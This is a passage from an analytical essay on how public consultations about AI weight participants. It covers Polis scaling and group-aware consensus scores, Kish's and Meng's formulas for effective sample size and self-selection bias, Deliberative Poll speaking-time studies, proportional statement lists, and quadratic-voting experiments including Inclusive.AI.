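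Changing the tallies is not enough for Polis, because heavy voters also influence the axes of its map. An analyst could shrink their rows in the vote table before drawing the axes. In the earlier taxi example, ten heavy voters disagreed about fares and a hundred light voters disagreed about safety, and the fares disagreement counted ten times as much as the safety one. If the analyst divides each person's row by the square root of the number of votes that person cast, the two disagreements count equally. If the analyst divides by the number of votes instead, the safety disagreement counts ten times as much as the fares one, in proportion to the number of people who disagreed about each.

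Dividing by the number of votes makes the map less reliable, though it may look like the obvious choice to someone who believes in equality. A person with one vote would add 100 times as much squared deviation as a person with 100 votes, and the axes could depend on which statements the least active participants happened to see. Dividing by the square root is a compromise between equality and reliability, much like the one in Polis's scaling factor.

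#### Estimating what light voters think

Another option is to estimate each person's opinions and then average those estimates, as Salganik and Levy's slower model does for wiki surveys. But the estimates for people who cast few votes then depend heavily on everyone else's votes.

Suppose the analyst adds ten imaginary votes to each person's record, five for side A and five for side B, to match the split in the pooled tally. Each heavy voter's estimated support for side A becomes 95 out of 100, or 95%. Each light voter's becomes 5 out of 20, or 25%, though she never voted for side A. The average over all 100 people is 32%, more than three times the true figure of 10%.

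If the imaginary votes follow the per-person average instead, with one for side A and nine for side B, the result is 13.6%. Both versions weight each person's estimate equally, so a convener needs to report more than the fact that everyone counted once.

#### Reweighting to the population

Giving each participant equal weight does not correct for differences in who joined. To do that, analysts divide people into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44, and multiply each cell's votes by that cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

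Suppose again that the ten supporters of side A came from a group of 20 invited people and the ninety supporters of side B from a group of 900. Each of the ten then stands for two people, and each of the ninety stands for ten. Side A's share falls from 10% to about 2%, which is correct for the 920 people invited if those who stayed away agree with the members of their group who took part. The analyst has to know the size and membership of each group, which a file of anonymous votes doesn't show.

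### How many people a weighted result is worth

Unequal weights make a result less precise even when they don't bias it. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses this as an effective number of people. If person *i* has weight *wᵢ*, then

effective number = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²

In the pooled tally of the 100-person example, ten people have a weight of 90 and ninety have a weight of 10. The weights add up to 1,800 and their squares add up to 90,000, so the formula gives 1,800² / 90,000, or 36. The pooled tally is therefore about as precise as an average over 36 equally weighted people. When opinion is evenly split, the usual margin of error is about 1/√*n*, so it grows from 10 percentage points with 100 people to about 17 with 36.

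This loss is separate from the bias, because the effective number would be 36 even if the heavy voters held the same mix of opinions as everyone else. Their opinions caused the 40-point error in the example, and adding more participants like them would not remove it.

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a penalty that is equivalent when the sample is a small part of the population. The analyst divides the number of people by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is about 1.78, and 100 / 2.78 is again about 36.

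The same formula gives the effective number of people left after reweighting. For the 920 invited people, the weights of two and ten leave an effective number of about 94 out of 100, which is a small loss for removing an error of eight percentage points. Larger corrections reduce the effective number more. The international group in Recursive Public had 528 members, about 65% of them men. Reweighting it to equal numbers of men and women would leave an effective number of about 480. But 52% of the members were from the UK, which has under 1% of the world's population. Reweighting to that share would leave only about 260, because the British members would hardly count at all.

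### What reweighting can't repair

A cell's weight applies to everyone in it, so reweighting can't correct for differences between the people in a cell who joined and those who didn't. Suppose a city has 1,000 women aged 30 to 44, and half of them support a rule about chatbots. If 12% of the supporters join and 8% of the opponents, the sample contains 60 supporters and 40 opponents. Doubling or halving the cell's weight leaves support within it at 60%.

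Smaller cells help only if they separate supporters from opponents. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, so optimism would be a good trait to weight by, but a convener would first have to know how common it is in the whole population. Measuring that would take a survey that doesn't also over-recruit optimists.

Weighting also cannot make up for the absence of people who had no chance of taking part, such as those who failed the screening questions in Collective Constitutional AI. For everyone else, the ideal weight is one divided by the person's chance of being in the data. Meng observes that analysts never know this chance when people select themselves, and that small mistakes about it can cause large errors. Someone with a 1% chance should represent 100 people, but if the analyst thinks the chance is 0.1%, that person will represent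 1,000.

Meng also provides an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether they are in the data. In a perfect random sample, *ρ* is zero on average. In a self-selected sample it can be positive or negative, and nobody can work it out from the sample alone.

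Meng's example is a poll answered by 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible American voters, when the public is evenly split. If 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer, *ρ* is about −0.005, the square root is about 9.95 and *σ* is 0.5, which gives an error of −0.025. The poll therefore shows Trump losing by 47.5% to 52.5%. Because of this bias, the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 from a simple random sample.

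The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers is under a tenth of a percentage point, so the poll's result would look almost certain. Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A convener who reports that a hundred thousand people took part in an open consultation has said very little about its accuracy.

### Is equal weight unfair to people who care more?

Equal weight lets 60 people with a mild preference defeat 40 with a strong one. Its defenders can reply that how much people take part is a poor guide to who feels strongly, especially if activity depends more on resources than on strength of feeling, as Verba believes. They can also accept that intensity matters and ask people how strongly they feel, as long as everyone gets the same means of expressing it.

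That answers the complaint about strength of feeling better than the one about stakes. When a convener knows that a decision could cost taxi drivers half their income, it seems odd to give each of them the same weight as someone who never takes a taxi. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend equal votes only where stakes are roughly equal. Conveners who count everyone equally already make a judgment about stakes when they decide whom to include. A town that consults only its residents about a new road gives them equal weight and everyone else none. Equality within a group is easier to defend when the group is made up of the people the decision affects.

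### Refusals in random samples

Random invitations don't produce a random sample if many people refuse, because refusing is a form of self-selection. In Fishkin's format, the *Deliberative Poll*, researchers interview a random sample, invite them to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Fishkin and Luskin explain in *The Academic debate* that researchers compare those who attend with those who gave the first interview but stayed away. This can show whether the people who came had different opinions at the start, but it can't show whether people who refused the first interview differed from those who came.

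Bias from refusals does less harm in a small sample than the same bias would in a large open poll, because the small sample's wider margin of error is more likely to include the true figure. Suppose bias shifts both results by two percentage points on a question that splits the public evenly. With 400 people, the margin is five points, and the range contains the true figure about 88% of the time. With 40,000 volunteers, the margin is half a point, and the range almost never contains it.

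However, a random sample isn't always the better choice. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those people with a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of the population. The survey would be more accurate only if the selection correlation in the larger dataset were more than about 26 times as strong as in the survey. A company that surveys its own users might conceivably reach 80% of them, but an open consultation of the general public will reach a far smaller share.

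### Unequal talk among people who count equally

Even a perfect sample doesn't guarantee equal influence once people start talking to each other. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, studied this in "Shaping Our Future", an online Deliberative Poll held over two days in May 2021. The 664 young Americans who took part discussed electoral reform on the first day and climate and economic inequality on the second. They met in groups of about ten, 116 in all, and software moderated the discussions and transcribed 9,810 speeches. Most participants were recruited through 35 colleges and other higher education institutions rather than by random draw, so the results are better evidence about moderated discussion than about random samples.

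People spoke for very different lengths of time. On the first day the average was 208 seconds, with a standard deviation of 203, and 61 of the 589 people in the analysis never spoke. If people were weighted by speaking time, Kish's formula would give an effective number of participants of about 300.

Speaking time differed by gender, race and education. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after adjusting for race and education. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People who already had a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than students working towards a bachelor's degree. Speaking time didn't always rise with education, though. People with less education than those students were more likely to stay silent on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke 26% longer than the students.

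Kim then looked at whether the people who talked more got their way. She counted a group as dominated if its average opinion moved towards the view its advantaged members had started with. She found domination in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how she defined advantage, which is close to what chance would produce. She also tested whether people changed their opinions more when they disagreed with the most expressive quarter of their group, and found a clear overall effect on only two of the eight proposals. On ranked-choice voting, people moved towards the expressive members, while on a climate proposal, greater disagreement was associated with lower support.

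Other studies of the format have reached similar conclusions. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) covers 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls and reports no routine or strong domination by advantaged participants. Siu, in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, argues that discussion doesn't have to be unequal. Much of this evidence comes from people close to the method. Fishkin co-wrote *Deliberative Distortions*, and Siu is deputy director of a Stanford centre that works on Deliberative Polling. The findings also may not apply to discussions without a moderator or balanced briefing materials.

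A Deliberative Poll limits the effect of volume in a way that Polis doesn't. The closing survey counts each person once, so someone who talks for 15 minutes can gain influence only by changing other people's minds. The studies of domination measure this influence for proposals that the organisers had already put on the agenda, so they can't show whether the 61 people who said nothing on the first day would have brought up something else.

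## The view that agreement across groups matters more than numbers

The participation view and the equal-weight view both count supporters but disagree about how much weight each supporter should get. The designers of Polis, and advocates of a wider family of methods known as *bridging*, instead look for statements that people on both sides of a divide accept. The number of people who take part from each side may matter little for that purpose.

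### What bridging is meant to do

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as whatever increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively or cooperate. They don't want everyone to believe the same things. They worry mainly about social media feeds, which favour the posts most likely to attract clicks and replies. They argue that this tends to reward divisive posts. Such a feed is a crude version of the participation view, because it gives the most attention to whatever provokes the most activity.

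One alternative is *diverse approval*, which favours items that win support from people who would normally disagree with whoever wrote them. In Twitter's Community Notes, for example, users write notes on misleading posts, and the site displays a note only if people with a range of viewpoints rate it helpful, so many ratings from one side aren't enough.

YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 federal election, applied the same idea to people. For each proposal, it published the plain percentage in favour next to a "Public Wisdom" percentage, which gave the most weight to participants with the highest credibility scores. Participants earned credibility mainly by writing comments that people on the other side of the issue supported. The weights were unequal but open, though people who voted without writing anything presumably had little chance to earn credibility.

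The case for diverse approval is partly psychological. People may take a claim more seriously when someone who usually disagrees with them endorses it. There is only limited evidence that diverse approval identifies material that brings people together, as Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge.

Small and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis, that showing people their common ground during a conversation would help settle deadlocked policy questions. In the Uber consultation, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance. A government looking for a rule that both sides could accept would find this useful whichever side had more participants.

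### The score

Group-aware consensus turns this aim into a number. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the rate of agreement with a statement as

(1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

where the votes include disagrees and passes. It then multiplies the rates of all the groups together. Small and colleagues say that the score is highest when every group tends to agree, and that it helps to protect against a tyranny of the majority.

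Suppose 810 of the 900 people in one group agree with a statement, and 20 of the 100 people in the other. The rates are 811/902, or 0.899, and 21/102, or 0.206, and the score is their product, about 0.185. If the first group doubles in size and 1,620 of its 1,800 members agree, the score is still about 0.185, while support in a pooled tally rises from 83% to 86%. The formula therefore implies that the size of a group hardly matters, though Small and colleagues don't say so outright.

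The score can rank statements very differently from a headcount. If half of each group agrees with a second statement, it scores 0.25 and ranks above the first, even though it has 500 supporters and the first has 830. The second statement is hardly common ground, since half of each group didn't agree with it. It ranks higher because a gap between the groups lowers the score, as does a lack of support.

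Each member of the small group also has much more influence than a member of the large group. If one person in the small group switches from disagree to agree, the first statement's score rises by 0.0088. The same switch in the large group adds 0.00023, about a thirty-ninth as much. Group size accounts for a factor of nine, and the rest arises because a product of rates rises most when the lowest rate increases.

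That extra weight may be fair if the small group consists of taxi drivers whose incomes are at risk. But the formula gives the same weight to any hundred people who vote alike, whether or not the decision affects them.

### Where numbers still matter

The product has no term for a group that never joins. If the 100 people in the small group had stayed away, Polis would still have divided the other 900, because it always forms at least two groups. If it had split them into two groups of 450, and 405 people in each had agreed, the score would be 0.81. A convener would see apparently strong agreement across a divide, even though the people on the other side of the main divide were absent.

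A group whose members join but rarely vote has less influence, because the added 1 and 2 in the formula pull rates based on few votes towards one half. If 100 members of a group vote on a statement and all disagree, the group's rate is 1/102, or about 0.01, and the statement has almost no chance. If only three members have seen it and all three disagree, the rate is 1/5. If no members have seen it, the rate is one half, and the statement in the first example would score 0.45, more than twice its score after the small group voted on it.

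The same correction lowers the scores of statements that arrive late, since they tend to have fewer votes. A statement with four votes in each of two groups, all of them "agree", scores 0.69, which would have fallen just short of the 0.723 needed to enter Anthropic's public constitution.

The score also depends on how Polis draws the groups. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule, and 900 agree and 100 disagree. If the 100 opponents also vote alike on other statements and form their own group, the rule scores about 0.01. If the same 100 are spread evenly over two groups of 500, it scores 0.81. Opponents can block the rule only if their votes on other statements place them in the same group, and people who leave after a few statements have little opportunity to cast those votes.

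The number of groups also affects how statements rank. For example, a large group might agree with statement X at a rate of 90% and with statement Y at 40%, while a small group agrees at 20% and 50%. Without the corrections for small numbers, X scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and Y scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. If the software splits the large group in two, and both halves vote as the whole did, X scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16, and Y scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.08. X now ranks above Y because the large group's opinion counts twice. Since heavy voters have the most influence on the axes, they also influence which groups Polis splits.

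In Gelauff's data, Polis reported two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. Polis allows at most five groups, so a public with six distinct camps can't have a term for each. Gelauff also couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes, so it is hard for an outsider to check whether a different grouping would have changed the ranking.

The calculation also doesn't distinguish serious divisions from trivial ones. Ovadya and Thorburn list this as an open problem for bridging in general, and contrast deep political divides with harmless ones, like the one between librarians and people who like fishing. If the liveliest disagreement in a conversation about chatbots is over whether they should use emojis, agreement across that divide may be weak evidence that people agree on anything important.

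Finally, the score ignores how strongly people feel. A mild disagree, a furious one and a pass all have the same effect, because each adds a vote without adding an agree. A group in which 20 people agree and 80 don't care gets the same rate as one in which 20 agree and 80 are appalled.

### Common ground or a fair list

A policymaker won't read hundreds of statements, so somebody has to choose a few. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, explain that choosing the statements with the highest rates of agreement can leave out a large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every statement chosen comes from the first set. Polis also lists statements that distinguish each opinion group from the others, but Halpern and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee fair representation either.

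They treat the choice as an election in which the statements are candidates and the list is a committee. Their basic standard is called *justified representation*. With 1,000 participants and ten places on the list, any 100 people who all approve of the same statement are numerous enough to claim a place, so at least one of them must approve of something on the list.

*Proportional approval voting* meets this standard. Each person's first approved statement on the list counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and the rule selects the list with the highest total. If camps of 51 and 49 people share no approved statements, each gets five places on a ten-place list. A sixth statement for the larger camp would add 51/6, or 8.5, to the total, which is less than the 49/5, or 9.8, added by the smaller camp's fifth.

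Proportional representation has a different aim from bridging, and it makes numbers matter again. On a list of ten, camps of 900 and 100 people would get nine places and one place. If the larger camp brought another 900 supporters, it would take all ten, because 100 people out of 1,900 are too few to claim a tenth of the list. Doubling one side's turnout can therefore change a proportional list a good deal, though it barely changes group-aware consensus. A convener who wants proportional representation still has to worry about who joined.

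Incomplete votes make a fair list harder to find. Halpern and colleagues report that participants in the Taiwanese ride-sharing conversation voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 submitted statements. Suppose half the participants approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve of both 2 and 3. A list of two has to include statement 1, or half the participants will approve of nothing on it. But all three statements have 50% approval, so the totals don't show which one the list needs. Only votes from people who voted on at least two of the three can show that the same people support 2 and 3. As with the axes of the Polis map, people who vote on many statements supply most of this information.

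Halpern and colleagues prove that if the software decides in advance which statements each person will see, the number of participants it needs for a guarantee can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, which is impossible in practice. Their method needs far fewer people because it shows new participants the statements that look promising based on earlier votes. But this means early voters influence what later ones see, much as they do under Polis's routing.

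They tested the method on 13 sets of Polis data, using lists of five, seven and ten statements. Most of the real votes were missing, so they first predicted them with the kind of software that recommends films. They also removed statements that more than 60% of participants approved of, since near-universal approval makes the standard trivial to meet. A list of the most-approved statements, chosen with access to all the votes, fell below their test level in 38% of cases. The adaptive method reached that level in 83% of cases with only 20 votes per person. Some lists below the level may still be fair, because reaching it is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

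These results show that common ground is only part of what a policymaker may need to know, since a list on which everybody agrees could leave out the main concern of every group. The results don't show that group-aware consensus is wrong. Halpern and colleagues criticise how Polis selects statements for its lists, and the statements they removed are the ones most likely to interest someone looking for common ground.

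Venkat (2024), in an MIT master's thesis titled *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran a randomised trial that asked a nationally representative sample how well Polis's summary and two others represented their concerns. One of the other two came from computational social choice, the field in which Halpern and colleagues work, and it consistently did better than Polis's.

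The other rival came from abstract argumentation, which represents arguments and the conflicts between them. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) proposes a method of this kind. It finds sets of arguments that don't contradict one another and can be defended against objections, then uses votes to choose a few sets that represent the participants. This addresses a weakness of Polis, whose calculations use only the votes and so can't be used to check whether two statements in a summary are compatible.

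Venkat's trial is good evidence that Polis's summary leaves some people feeling less well represented than they could be. It is weaker evidence against bridging, because people may feel best represented by a summary that repeats their own concerns, while a bridging summary is supposed to show them what they share with others. The trial also couldn't show which summary would lead to a better decision. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before conveners can use it in practice.

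### Is a pattern of votes a consensus?

In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that Polis's designers have changed the meaning of "consensus". In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people reach a consensus by discussing a question with one another, whereas in Polis, consensus is a pattern that software finds in the votes of people who may never have communicated. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus" and thinks they separate public opinion from the conflicts and the people behind it.

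Connor's interest began with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His association tried Polis once and gave it up, partly over data protection and partly because the statements Polis identified as consensus were unrelated in substance. He thinks consensus requires people to talk in person. Connor found no other public complaint of this kind, so his experience may not be typical. She also describes consensus statements as those with the most agree votes within each opinion group, which isn't how group-aware consensus works. But her objection applies to both calculations, because neither takes account of what the statements mean.

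Connor also objects that the designers treat political conflict as noise. In a 2018 talk, Christopher Small said that once the manoeuvring and backroom dealing are taken away, there are ideas that can bring different sides together. Connor replies that conflict is part of democracy. Tenants and landlords may agree that housing should be safe but still fight over who pays for it, and a ranking by agreement puts the question of safety above the question of who pays.

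She illustrates the danger of empty agreement with an experiment by Polis's developers, who asked Anthropic's Claude to write statements likely to win consensus in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude wrote about wanting a safe and thriving community, which is hard to disagree with but also hard to act on. The developers couldn't test the statements on residents.

The statements that residents wrote and widely supported in 2018 were much more specific. For example, 509 people agreed and 23 disagreed that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it. Broad agreement can therefore be specific, but a convener can't tell from a high score alone whether people share a demand or a platitude.

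### The designers' replies

Nobody at the Computational Democracy Project responded to Connor, so the replies have to come from what the designers have said elsewhere. In a 2022 public interview, Colin Megill, who co-founded the project with Small, defended the absence of a reply button. He said that most people on social media only read, and a few write most of the content, because writing takes effort. Voting takes almost none, so nearly everyone can contribute. This is a serious answer to concerns about unequal participation, since open discussion may well give even more influence to the most active people. It is also compatible with a different reason that, as Connor points out, Megill gave in 2016, which was that votes without replies form a table that machines are good at analysing.

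Another reply is that Polis doesn't hide disagreement. For each group, it looks for statements on which the group's votes differ most from everyone else's. In the first example, suppose everyone who didn't agree disagreed. The estimated rate of disagreement is 81/102 in the small group and 91/902 in the large one, so members of the small group are about eight times as likely to disagree. Polis combines this ratio with a measure of statistical confidence. A policymaker who reads about both groups can therefore learn that a popular proposal has determined opponents. However, the software first looks for statements that a group supports, and considers those the group rejects only if there are none.

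Small and colleagues accept that Polis misses something about how strongly participants feel. They say that it isn't good at ranking priorities, and mention a plan to let participants mark a statement as important to them.

The designers' most general reply is that Polis isn't meant to decide anything. Small and colleagues describe its output as a map, made by the people on it, "to be fed to subsequent processes". In Taiwan, face-to-face discussion and the drafting of laws followed the online stage. On this account, ignoring numbers isn't a fault in the score, because elected officials can weigh numbers, stakes and costs later.

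The reply is convincing where such a stage exists and the people running it know who is missing from the map, but less so where the score determines the outcome. For Anthropic's public constitution, the ranking went almost directly into the list of principles, with no further debate among the participants. Even where officials deliberate later, they will probably spend more time on the statements at the top of the report, so the score has some influence on the decision.

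Self-selection can also affect later stages of a process. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan process on AI regulation in which 104 people voted in Polis by 17 December 2024, and 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei three days later. The organisers used the opinion groups and the most divisive statements to build a decision tree for the workshop, so the Polis map helped people discuss their differences, as its designers intended. But the 44 attendees were self-selected, and people missing from the map could easily have been missing from the workshop too.

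## The view that intensity should be asked for directly

Group-aware consensus counts a furious objection the same as a mild one, and the people who stay longest may have more free time rather than stronger feelings. A convener who thinks intensity deserves some weight can avoid both problems by asking people how much they care. If everyone can answer in the same way, someone who leaves after ten minutes can express as much concern as someone who stays all evening.

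### From rating scales to budgets

The simplest way to ask is with a rating scale. In the version that Cavaillé and colleagues tested, people first say whether they favour or oppose a proposal, then whether they do so a great deal, moderately or a little. Their answers are scored from −3 to +3. In a follow-up question, they can also rate how important the issue is to them personally, from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two answers gives a score between −15 and +15.

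On these scales, a respondent can call every issue extremely important without giving anything up, and some people choose the strongest answer because their party expects it. The ratings from −10 to 10 in OpenAI's follow-up exercise have the same weakness.

The importance mark that Small and colleagues planned for Polis in 2021 is simpler. Without a limit on marks, participation volume would again affect the results, since Ben could mark 100 statements and Ana only seven. If each had five marks, Ana could use as many as Ben, though she would choose from a much shorter list.

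Five marks are already a small budget. A convener who wants finer answers can give each person 100 tokens to divide among the issues, but then the rule for converting tokens into votes matters. If each token counts as one vote, someone who wants as much influence as possible should put all her tokens on the issue where a vote is worth most to her, even if she cares almost as much about a second one.

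*Quadratic voting* makes each additional vote on an issue cost more than the last. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four, and three cost nine. A budget of 100 credits buys ten votes on one issue, or five votes on each of four. The tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, so a person who has already bought several votes on one issue can get more votes for her credits on other issues.

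Write *uₖ* for how much she cares about issue *k*, and *B* for her budget. If a vote has the same influence on every issue, and she spends everything, her best choice is

*vₖ* = √*B* × *uₖ* / √(Σⱼ *uⱼ*²)

The number of votes a person casts on each issue is therefore proportional to how much she cares about it. If she has 100 credits and cares about fares and safety in a ratio of 3 to 4, she casts six votes on fares and eight on safety.

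Intense minorities can win under this quadratic rule, but less easily than with one vote per credit. Suppose 60 people care equally about four proposals and support the first, while 40 people care only about the first and oppose it. The 60 cast five votes each on it and the 40 cast ten each, so the minority wins by 400 to 300. With one vote per credit, and the 60 still dividing their credits evenly, the minority would win by 4,000 to 1,500. Sixteen single-minded opponents could then defeat the 60, compared with 31 under the quadratic rule.

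A quadratic budget would also remove much of the weight that heavy voters have in Polis. If people could buy fractions of a vote, Ana could spend her 100 credits on about 3.8 votes for each of her seven statements, while Ben cast one vote on each of his 100. Their squared votes would both add up to 100, so neither would have more influence on the map's axes just by answering more statements. Ana's scaling factor is also about 3.8, but it leaves the axes unchanged. In a pooled tally, Ben would still have 100 votes to Ana's 26, a much smaller gap than 100 to seven.

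### Do budgeted votes show who cares?

To test a measure of intensity, researchers need some other sign of who cares. Cavaillé and colleagues used what people did after answering. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans, from a panel designed to represent the population, for their views on ten proposals, such as a border wall, equal pay and a $15 minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to the rating scale, the rating scale with the importance question, or quadratic voting with 100 credits.

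Respondents then learned that 40 of them would win $100 in a lottery, and decided how much of the prize they would give to a campaign group if they won. They could choose one of four groups, which were for or against gun control or immigration. (Rules on research money later prevented the team from passing on the donations, but respondents didn't know this when they chose.)

In a second survey four months later, 1,569 respondents could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to a stranger who had supported immigration and opposed gun control, a combination that forced most of them to decide which issue mattered more.

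On the rating scale, many respondents chose the strongest support for gun control, including people who gave nothing to the cause. Quadratic voting separated these respondents better, because those who gave less also tended to buy fewer votes. The gap in gun-related donations between the two ends of the scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with ratings. In the second survey, quadratic votes were at least twice as strongly associated with behaviour as ratings were on all four measures. The importance question strengthened the association by at most half, and its improvement was not statistically clear on any of the six measures in the two surveys.

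This is good evidence that a budget identifies people who care a great deal, but it is less clear that a budget predicts everyone's behaviour better. Seven votes on a proposal used 49 of a person's 100 credits, and few people bought more, so people at the end of the quadratic scale are much rarer than people at the end of the rating scale. Cavaillé and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise in the answers grew along with the information. In the smaller second survey, they couldn't rule out that the importance question worked as well as quadratic voting, which should interest conveners because the question is easy to add.

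Intensity and stake can differ, but on three issues people with more at stake also tended to spend more credits. Nearly everyone supported equal pay on the rating scale, so the answers hardly distinguished women from men. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes people bought in favour. There was a similar pattern for parental leave among people who had young children or planned to have them, and for gun control and gun ownership.

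Cavaillé and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot and colleagues, 2017), as evidence that individual respondents spread out their answers in this way when they have a budget. Neither result shows that the quadratic rule is the cause. People might answer more carefully simply because they have to compare the issues. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest testing this with a budget in which each additional vote on an issue uses the same amount.

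### The Inclusive.AI experiments

OpenAI reported that participants in Inclusive.AI, one of its grant projects, saw methods as fairer and more democratic when those methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) describe the full experiment in a later paper, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members govern it by voting with tokens recorded on a blockchain.

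The experiment was about gender stereotypes in AI-generated images. Participants saw what OpenAI's image generator DALL·E produced for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" and talked to a chatbot about whether they would want it to be different. They could also discuss the subject with each other. They then divided tokens among four options: keeping the current model, using additional information about the user, tracking and applying the user's preferences, or adding flags or tags to requests.

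The software randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. Two used quadratic voting. The other two used what the team calls ranked or weighted voting, in which people also divide tokens among the options, but without the quadratic rule for converting tokens into votes. For each method, everyone had the same number of tokens in one condition, and in the other 20% of the participants held 80% of them, as early adopters of a technology might.

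The unequal split is extreme. Among 100 people with 10,000 tokens in total, 20 would have 400 each and 80 would have 25 each. At a flat price, the 20 have four fifths of the votes. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, quadratic pricing reduces that share to half, because each of the 20 gets 20 votes and each of the others gets five. The condition is also realistic, since DAOs mostly weight votes by the tokens that members own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on blockchains and AI, calls that practice inherently plutocratic.

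The 2026 paper covers 177 participants. The first round had 102 people from countries in the global South, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, counts 183, with the extra six in the second round. The team wanted to include underserved groups, but 73% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and about half used AI tools almost every day, so they probably don't represent those groups as a whole.

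The table gives the average share of tokens that participants put on each option. Most rows add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.

| Round and condition | Keep the model | Use more user information | Apply tracked preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal tokens | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
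| Global South, ranked, equal tokens | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal tokens | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users, ranked, equal tokens | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

In the first round, the voting method made a statistically significant difference to how people divided their tokens (*p* ≈ 0.02). People using quadratic voting put about 11 percentage points less on additional user information. In the second round, the methods did not differ significantly. How the team distributed the tokens had no significant effect in either round.

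Part of the first-round difference may come from how quadratic voting converts tokens into votes. Someone with 100 tokens who copied the average split under quadratic voting with equal tokens would put 16 on user information and 32 on tracked preferences, which gives them 4 and about 5.7 votes. User information therefore gets about 70% as many votes as tracked preferences with only half as many tokens. Under ranked voting with equal tokens, it gets about 80% as many votes, so the methods differ less in votes than in tokens. The averages also can't show which option won in the conditions with unequal tokens, because each person's split counts equally regardless of how many tokens they held.

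In their earlier report, Sharma and colleagues found that participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic of the four combinations. A follow-up by Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used the same four conditions with 114 Americans, who watched a clip of a 2020 presidential debate, read an AI model's account of it and voted on how to improve such accounts. The option to provide more specific facts received the largest average share of tokens in every condition.

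The follow-up only partly supports the preference for quadratic voting with equal tokens. Participants in that condition worried less about unexpected outcomes. People with equal tokens also scored the process about 0.8 points higher on political equality. But that score came from two questions that, read literally, are about society rather than the vote: whether wealthy individuals have more political influence than ordinary citizens, and whether ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. Of the four conditions, average satisfaction was lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens (3.89 out of 5) and highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens (4.17).

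Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't support this because it had no condition with one vote per person.

Even if the fairness ratings were entirely consistent, they wouldn't show that the results were accurate. A platform could discard participants' token allocations and publish a random result, and participants who never found out might rate its fairness just as highly. Perceived fairness still matters because people may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the method was fair. But testing accuracy would require separate evidence of who cared about stereotypes in images, such as the donations in the American survey.

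The design also limits how well the tokens measure intensity. All four options were answers to the same question, so participants could not use their tokens on other issues. Someone who hardly cared about stereotypes had as many tokens as someone who cared deeply, and their votes could show only which solution each preferred and by how much. In the American survey, by contrast, a vote on gun control left fewer credits for abortion or the minimum wage.

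Another limit is that little depended on the votes. Some participants in the follow-up doubted that developers would act on them, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that nobody has yet put this kind of community governance of AI alignment into practice. We don't know whether people would spend their tokens the same way if a company had promised to follow the result.

### What an equal budget leaves unequal

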